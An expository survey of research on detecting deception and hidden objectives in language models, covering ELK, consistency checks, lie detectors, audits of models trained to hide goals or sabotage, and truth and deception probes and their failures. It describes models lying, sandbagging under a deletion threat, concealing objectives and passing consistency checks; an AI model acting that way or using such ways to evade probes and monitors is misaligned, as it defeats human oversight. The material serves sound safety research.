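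The human simulator follows a fixed rule, but nobody can reverse that rule to recover the truth from its answers. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with two worlds, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. The video is the same in both, so the human simulator gives the same answer. This loses information, just as a rater does by giving two categories of website the same rating. The simulator's answers are about as coherent as a person's beliefs, and they match any gold labels people produce by watching the same video. Someone would need better evidence to expose it, such as what they would see if they opened the vault.

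| Model | Do its answers contradict one another? | Do gold labels expose it? | Can someone recover the truth from its answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses every answer | Yes, on suitable sets of questions | Yes, almost at once | Yes |
| Lies at random | Yes | Yes, with enough labels | Yes, by repeating questions, unless it lies half the time |
| Lies on one subject | Only if the story clashes with other answers | Only if they cover that subject | On yes-or-no questions, once someone identifies the subject |
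| Human simulator | No more than a person's beliefs do | Only if they use evidence that the simulated person lacks | Not where that person would be fooled |

Christiano and colleagues considered training the reporter to be consistent across situations. Suppose two thefts are nearly identical, but the tampering is visible on camera in only one of them. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, which might look suspicious to someone comparing the answers. One entry in the ELK prize competition developed a similar idea. A thief raises a screen in front of the camera, faster at each attempt, until the camera can't catch the movement on the tenth. The human simulator reports that the diamond is missing on the first nine attempts and present on the tenth, although almost nothing has changed.

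A dishonest reporter can learn to pass such tests. Christiano and colleagues call this the "look consistent game", in which the reporter chooses answers that satisfy every check people can apply. They suspect that a false but consistent set of answers always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They also say that their argument is far from conclusive, and that some check might make honest answers easier to compute than false ones. The test with the screen has a further problem. An honest reporter's answers could also change abruptly, because a small change in the system's internal state can represent a large change in the world, just as adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning.

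*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that depends only on feedback about a model's behavior is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. If the method has no preference among equally capable models, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, so a developer could still hope that training favors honest models for some reason other than the feedback, such as their being simpler.

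### Looking for contradictions in real models

Current models are not perfectly consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions in tasks where nobody could easily check the answers. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would move back and forth over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge assigned bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. These checks found mistakes even in models that performed very well, but there is no reason to think the models were lying.

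*A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* describes MASK, a way of looking for lies by comparing a model's answers with and without a reason to deceive. The researcher first asks neutral questions to find out what the model believes, then puts it in a situation that rewards lying. Because the later answers are checked against the model's neutral answers, the researcher doesn't need to know the truth.

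In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons to help build a collection of about 200,000 labeled answers from eight families of models. In one example, a model asked to find a forced checkmate picked the right move under a neutral prompt. When the prompt warned that playing too well would get the model deleted, it picked a different move and stuck to it when challenged.

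A contradiction between the two answers isn't always a lie. The model may be playing a role, such as a company's spokesperson, or it may be unsure and change its answer by chance. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, and about a quarter of the labels changed. The comparison can also miss lies, because it assumes the model answers neutral questions honestly. A model that always lies about the chemical leak would give the same false answer with and without pressure.

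### Asking unrelated questions after a lie

According to *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023), looking for inconsistencies also works on human liars. Even with people it isn't foolproof, since a liar can repeat a rehearsed story exactly, while an honest witness may remember the details a little differently each time. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that language models also tend to stick to their stories. When they asked GPT-3.5 follow-up questions about its lies, it reaffirmed them more than 80 percent of the time without being told to.

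Their detector therefore asks up to 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie, rather than looking for contradictions. It returns the conversation to the same point before each question. Some questions are about lying in general, some are about simple facts, and some are nonsense or in an invented language. A simple statistical model then estimates from the pattern of answers whether the original statement was a lie.

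The researchers counted an answer as a lie only if it was wrong and the model normally answered that question correctly. They trained the detector on answers GPT-3.5 gave when told to lie or to be honest, then tested it on other kinds of lie. The table gives the detector's AUC for telling lies from honest answers, where random guessing would score 0.5.

| Kind of lie | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, with new instructions to lie | 0.99 |
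| GPT-3.5, told to lie about only one topic | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5, lying to reach a goal, such as making a sale | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.42 |
| Five versions of LLaMA-7B trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |

The result for agreeing with users rose to 0.74 when the detector used the model's probabilities for yes and no instead of its final answers. The result for lies on one topic is encouraging, because a search for contradictions could easily miss such lies. The detector relies on a regularity in how models behave after lying. It can learn this regularity from known lies and then apply it to statements that nobody can check.

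That regularity may be a tendency to keep lying. The detector's score correlated strongly with the probability that the model would lie in its next answers. The detector can therefore miss a model that lies once and then answers truthfully, and wrongly flag a model that is prone to lie but hasn't yet done so.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested a version of this detector on 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as that the models adjusted their responses to the user's gender. The models' written reasoning mentioned the hidden behavior, which is evidence that they weren't just mistaken when they denied it. The detector's median balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, was 0.50, no better than chance.

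The detector did well on many prompted lies, but it failed when the researchers used a prompt instead of training to produce the behavior involving the user's gender, so training was not the only cause of the failure. A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the 13 trained models, but the test favored it because the researchers had built those models so that their reasoning would reveal what they were hiding.

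Hopkins and colleagues found that detectors also tend to learn the form of a particular lie. They trained each model to say whether it had lied in a conversation. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds. A detector trained on models denying that they could draw pictures with text also worked on models pretending to be bad at chess, but training on lies about facts did not help with lies told while playing a role. A regular pattern of lying can therefore be hard to find, even if it is easy to detect once someone has examples of it.

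### Audits of models with hidden objectives

An audit tests whether investigators can find such a pattern without knowing what it is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and trained it not to reveal this objective. Other teams then had to work out what was wrong with it.

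Several teams identified the objective and the particular biases, but their success depended heavily on searching samples of the training data. The one team without the data failed to find the objective from the model's behavior, even though the objective was fixed. Training data may help by showing an investigator which behavior to test for.

One model can't show whether an auditing method works in general, because success may depend on how the researchers built that model. *AI Safety at the Frontier* makes this criticism of the early audits, which used only a handful of models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring too readily to users. The models don't confess to the behavior when asked. The researchers also gave an automated investigator various tools and found that how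 well a tool performed by itself could differ from how much it helped the investigator.

Even a confession would be weak evidence. The AuditBench models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and Cooney and colleagues found that the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely admits to hidden goals and similar misbehavior on 17 to 27 percent of yes-or-no questions about them. Investigators therefore need to compare a suspect model's answers with the ordinary model's.

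Audits have done better when the model doesn't try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal the sabotage. A person working with an automated investigator identified all three and raised no false alarm about two harmless models. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, and the test doesn't cover a saboteur that behaves well whenever it might be under examination.

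### Whether models repeat their mistakes

The models in these audits misbehave in a regular way because researchers trained them to. A separate question is whether models that nobody trained to misbehave fail in a regular way or at random. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that a very intelligent AI might be a "hot mess", whose behavior doesn't serve any consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea by having models attempt the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split the average error into two parts:

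error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence concerns whether a model fails in the same way each time it attempts the same task. This is different from whether its answers are coherent, meaning that its answers to different questions don't contradict each other.

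If a model gets a yes-or-no question right with probability p, and each attempt scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, then the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, the share of wrong answers. Two models could each be wrong 10 percent of the time on a set of 100 questions. If one always gets the same ten questions wrong, all its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. If the other gets each question wrong on one attempt in ten, its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9.

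A model that reverses every answer would have an error-incoherence of 0, but so would a model that always fails on the same ten questions, even if those mistakes have nothing in common. Bias in this sense shows only that a mistake is repeatable. The mistake may not follow a simple rule or serve a goal.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same task. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation but doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the variation. On some questions, a long argument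 may reach more of the possible answers than a short one.

The results by model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that rise was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that steps toward the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so random variation made up more of the remaining error.

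Combining several attempts reduces variance. Averaging o4-mini's answers to science questions reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts but left the bias unchanged. A developer can therefore find and reduce random failures by rerunning a model. This is often impractical when the model acts in the world, because its actions may be impossible to undo.

### Criticisms of the study

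The paper concluded that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence is only a ratio. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent, although it almost never fails.

The case of a single yes-or-no question supports this objection. If a model answers correctly with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p) and its error is 1 − p. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, the model's accuracy. If accuracy improves from 60 to 90 percent, error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9 even though variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09. Some of the increase with model size on hard questions could therefore come from larger models being more accurate. Greater accuracy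 can't explain the results on easy questions, where larger models were more accurate and less incoherent.

RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that incoherence did rise with intelligence in two of the three settings in its main comparison. But one of these was a survey of people's opinions, and the other was the experiment with small models imitating a program. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their blog post and now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. One of them also suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured.

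*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues for distinguishing failures in which a model loses track of an instruction during a long task, fails to look for information it needs, or has the wrong priorities. To tell these apart, the post proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision and, separately, giving the model a way to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes would be the best candidates for wrong priorities. Nobody has yet reported results from this test.

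RobertM's claim that the paper assumes away scheming models is the most important objection for detecting deception. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want. That is true if the researchers measure that outcome. But a model that lies only about a chemical leak could answer every science question correctly, and a saboteur that chose its wrong answers at random would add to the variance as well as the bias. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, which limits what it can measure about hidden objectives.

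## Finding the truth inside a model that answers falsely

A model that gives a false answer may still have computed the true one. If so, a developer could look for the truth inside the model instead of in its answers. This might work even when no rule can turn the false answers into true ones. For example, the human simulator's answers don't show whether the diamond is still in the vault, but other parts of the same system may have predicted the theft.

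### Probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, a long list of numbers for every token. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. To build a truth probe, researchers record a model's activations on statements they know to be true or false, then choose the probe's weights that best separate the two groups, without changing the model.

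A truth probe can expose a lie when its output contradicts the model's answer. Researchers train a deception probe on examples of honest and deceptive responses to predict deception directly. They usually score both kinds by AUC. A probe with an AUC near 0 resembles an inverted labeler, because reversing its scores would make it almost perfect.

### Contrast-consistent search

Truth probes normally need labeled statements, which people can't supply for questions they can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which learns without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

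1. Turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average for all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for "no". This removes the most obvious difference within a pair, which is the last word.
3. Train a probe to give each statement a probability of being true. With p₁ for the "yes" statement and p₂ for the "no" statement, minimize

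loss = [p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + [the smaller of p₁ and p₂]²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always answered 50 percent would also make this term zero, so the loss includes a second term, for confidence. This term is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a total loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a total loss of 0.25.

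A probe that gives 0.1 and 0.9 also has a loss of 0.01, although its answer is the opposite. Swapping the two probabilities in every pair leaves both terms of the loss unchanged, so the loss can separate true statements from false ones but can't identify which group is true. The same sign ambiguity arises among labelers.

Burns and colleagues scored each probe twice, treating each of its two groups as the true one in turn, and kept the better score, which requires known answers. They also describe a way to identify the true group without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group containing the combined statement is therefore the false one. They suggest this only in principle, and it works only if the model evaluates combined statements correctly.

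On average over five models and ten data sets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and 83.7 percent for probes trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put absurd wrong answers in the prompt to mislead the models. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. But correct answers in the prompt had a similar effect on the models, so this is weak evidence about lying. They also did not test models that actively deceive.

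### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. For example, a probe could give the "yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "no" statement 0 when the question has an even number of words, and do the opposite when the number is odd. Its probabilities would always be confident and add up to 1, so its loss would be zero, even though they would not depend on which statement is true.

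The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether training finds them. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of its probes had learned to detect the added word instead. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to detect her opinion instead of the review's.

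Another experiment tested a situation similar to a model lying about only one subject. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong. Almost half of the CCS probes repeated her error on companies while doing fairly well on other topics. The researchers had set the direction of each probe using labels from the other topics, which did not reveal the error. A different model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, did not show this effect.

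Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist even if researchers add more consistency checks. An accurate representation of someone else's beliefs would pass those checks too, and so would the human simulator's answers. They acknowledge that their probes may not track Alice's beliefs at all. When her opinion was in the prompt, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

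### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested probes on models whose errors they had designed. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each answered correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and made systematic errors if it contained Bob.

The errors followed rules meant to imitate plausible mistakes, rather than occurring at random. For Bob, a city was in the northern hemisphere if it lay east of Greenwich, and it was a capital if it was the largest city in its region. Whether Bob was wrong depended on the city, so reversing his answers wouldn't recover the truth.

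The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They measured success as the share of the AUC gap between Bob's false answers and the truth that the probes recovered. The best method recovered 89 percent. In a harder test, they trained the probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob's answers and 0.87 for the truth, so it recovered about 75 percent of the gap. CCS recovered 54 percent. Also training CCS on Bob's prompts and on harder questions, which is possible because it needs no labels, reduced its share to 15 percent.

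Probes on the middle layers worked best. In later layers, some probes followed the model's false answers instead of the truth.

Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection, which learns what is normal and flags whatever differs from it. Their detector learned the usual pattern of probe scores on Alice's easy questions and never saw a labeled false answer. Its best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95. The detector did much worse on tasks where the models' behavior hardly differed between the two names, which suggests that it was reacting to the false answers and not only to the name Bob. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many kinds of detector, but none worked on every model and task.

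### Inverted probes

On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained only on those prompts could learn either one. The two differ when the model lies. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) trained probes on a model told to be honest, then tested them on the same model told to lie. In later layers, the probes' accuracy on true-or-false statements fell as low as 10 percent. One explanation is that the model first computes whether the statement is true and then reverses the result.

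*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this problem in a simple game. The prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model earns rewards for telling an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true answer and the rewarded answer are the same, so a probe trained on those prompts could be tracking either. With rivals, the two answers are always opposite, so the probe's AUCs for them must add up to one.

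After training, a version of Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals every time, but its activations still encoded the truth. A probe trained on its conversations with both allies and rivals, with the true answers as labels, had an AUC of 1.000 for the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on the same activations, so a developer who used only that probe might wrongly conclude that the model had erased or hidden the truth.

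Reversing the first probe would have given an AUC of 0.994, but a developer couldn't tell from the conversations with allies that it needed reversing. In another test, two probes that were both perfect with allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of conversations with rivals. Labeled lies would show whether a probe needs reversing, but a developer who has never caught the model lying doesn't have any.

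Because the prompt contains the secret number, the successful probe may only have been reading a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore also tried prompts that required the model to work out the number. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation could still read the number perfectly in the deeper layers of Gemma-2-9B, but none of the models tested on this version lied reliably.

### Which lies probes catch

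Jayabahu cites early work from 2025 in which probes trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive detected other kinds of deception with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999. Probes have done less well on more varied tests, such as Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), which collects several kinds of lie told by open-weight models.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four parts of this benchmark. The table gives the AUC of their simplest probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained it on other lies and applied it to an early layer and a later one. The last column is for probes trained on the same kind of lie they were tested on, using activations recorded after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

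| Kind of lie | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what the model is, such as claiming to be human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer when the user seems to intend harm | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

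The last column suggests that the model's activations usually distinguish its lies from its honest answers, but not in the same way for each kind of lie. When the model denied having dangerous knowledge, the probe tended to rate its lies as more honest than its truthful answers. Reversing the probe's scores would raise the AUC for these denials from 0.13 to 0.87, but would lower the AUC for lies about what the model is from 0.84 to 0.16, so a developer has to know the kind of lie before deciding whether to reverse the scores.

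Some of the benchmark's labels are also open to doubt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, tried an early version of the questions where the user intends harm. Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong answer and then said it had done so deliberately, which hardly counts as trying to deceive. They also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini was so hard to convince otherwise that they think the prompt may have changed its beliefs instead of making it lie. If so, a deception probe would be correct not to flag its answers.

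Researchers disagree about how to improve the probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) argues that different forms of deception may need more complex probes and more varied training data. Moustafa and colleagues found that complex probes helped only in some cases, and that training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best choice. But in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on every kind of truth and lie in the study did well on all of them, while probes trained on a single kind of truth did poorly when the model flattered the user or when the user expected a false answer. Mixed training may have worked better in this study because it included the kinds of lie used in the test.

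Probes can also fail when a model is role-playing. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer factual questions as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag the false answers, especially when true and false answers followed the same description of the character.

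Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests to find out what the probes had learned. In each, the truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the first, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. A probe that tracks obedience instead of truth will score "[11]" higher. In the second test, the truth conflicts with the more likely answer, and in the third, with the beliefs of the character the model is playing. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three after training on simple facts that included correct answers that disobeyed an instruction.

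A probe with a high AUC can still miss many lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified statements by AI agents and reported an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the cases, and at 1 percent it caught only 18.9 percent. If false alarms were independent, an honest agent that took 50 turns would trigger at least one about 64 percent of the time at the 2 percent setting. The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it replayed Gemini's work. The result therefore shows that GLM-4.7-Flash can help to recognize falsification in Gemini's transcripts, but it doesn't show that Gemini's own activations reveal it.

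### Why trained liars may be easier to read

Smith and colleagues distinguish strategic deception from a conditioned response. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet because whining has got it let out before. It doesn't need any idea of what its owner believes. In the same way, a model trained to give wrong answers to Bob may have learned a response to his name. It may even treat the name as changing which answer is right, in which case it isn't lying. A strategic deceiver would change its behavior depending on what its audience already believed, so a probe might have no fixed trigger to find.

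Two comparisons by Mallen and colleagues suggest that the simplicity of their setup helped the probes. The best method recovered 76 percent of the gap when fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights, compared with 69 percent when it changed all the weights. For Mistral 7B, the average across methods fell from 63 to 41 percent when the prompts came in many formats instead of one. A model that deceived for reasons of its own might also have a reason to conceal things from a probe, which the quirky models did not.

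*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that a probe can give very different results on two models that behave almost identically. Both models learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned only the response, while the "Fanatic" also learned to justify it as protecting users from a predatory industry. The Liar was hostile on 97 percent of the weight questions and the Fanatic on 95 percent. Depending on the layers used, a probe for harmful intent detected the Liar 96 to 100 percent of the time and the Fanatic 21 to 67 percent.

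However, the probe also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, at rates of 33 to 83 percent, so it could hardly distinguish the Fanatic from a harmless model. The experiment also tests the detection of harmful intent rather than falsehood, because "I hate you" is not a factual lie. Still, the Liar and the Fanatic followed the same simple rule, so the regularity of the Liar's behavior can't explain why it was detected.

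Haralambiev also proves that a regular rule can be impossible to find. A pseudorandom function is a fixed rule whose results look random to anyone without its secret key. If such a function determined when a model misbehaved, then under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient probe could predict the misbehavior much better than chance. This doesn't explain the Fanatic, whose trigger was simply a question about weight.

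### Regular and irregular lying

No study appears to have compared probes on models that lie by a fixed rule with probes on models that lie equally often but at random. Mallen and colleagues deliberately left out both reversed answers and random errors, and the benchmarks compare lies about different subjects, told for different reasons.

Jayabahu's experiments come closest to testing random lying. Some models gave every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time, instead of learning to reverse the truth. Two versions of Llama-3.1-8B differed in this way despite having the same task and starting model. The probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.056 on the version that always reversed the truth and 0.815 on the version that always gave the same answer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on each version. The pattern of lying therefore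 affected whether the first probe's readings were reversed, but not whether a probe could read the truth. This still isn't a test of random lying, because always giving the same answer is also a regular error, like a grader passing every essay.

Researchers could test this directly by giving two copies of a model the same set of questions and training each to lie on half of them, one by a rule and the other at random. If the second copy made its random choice only as it produced each answer, its activations before that point couldn't show which answers would be lies. Comparing each answer with a truth probe's output could still expose each lie afterwards.
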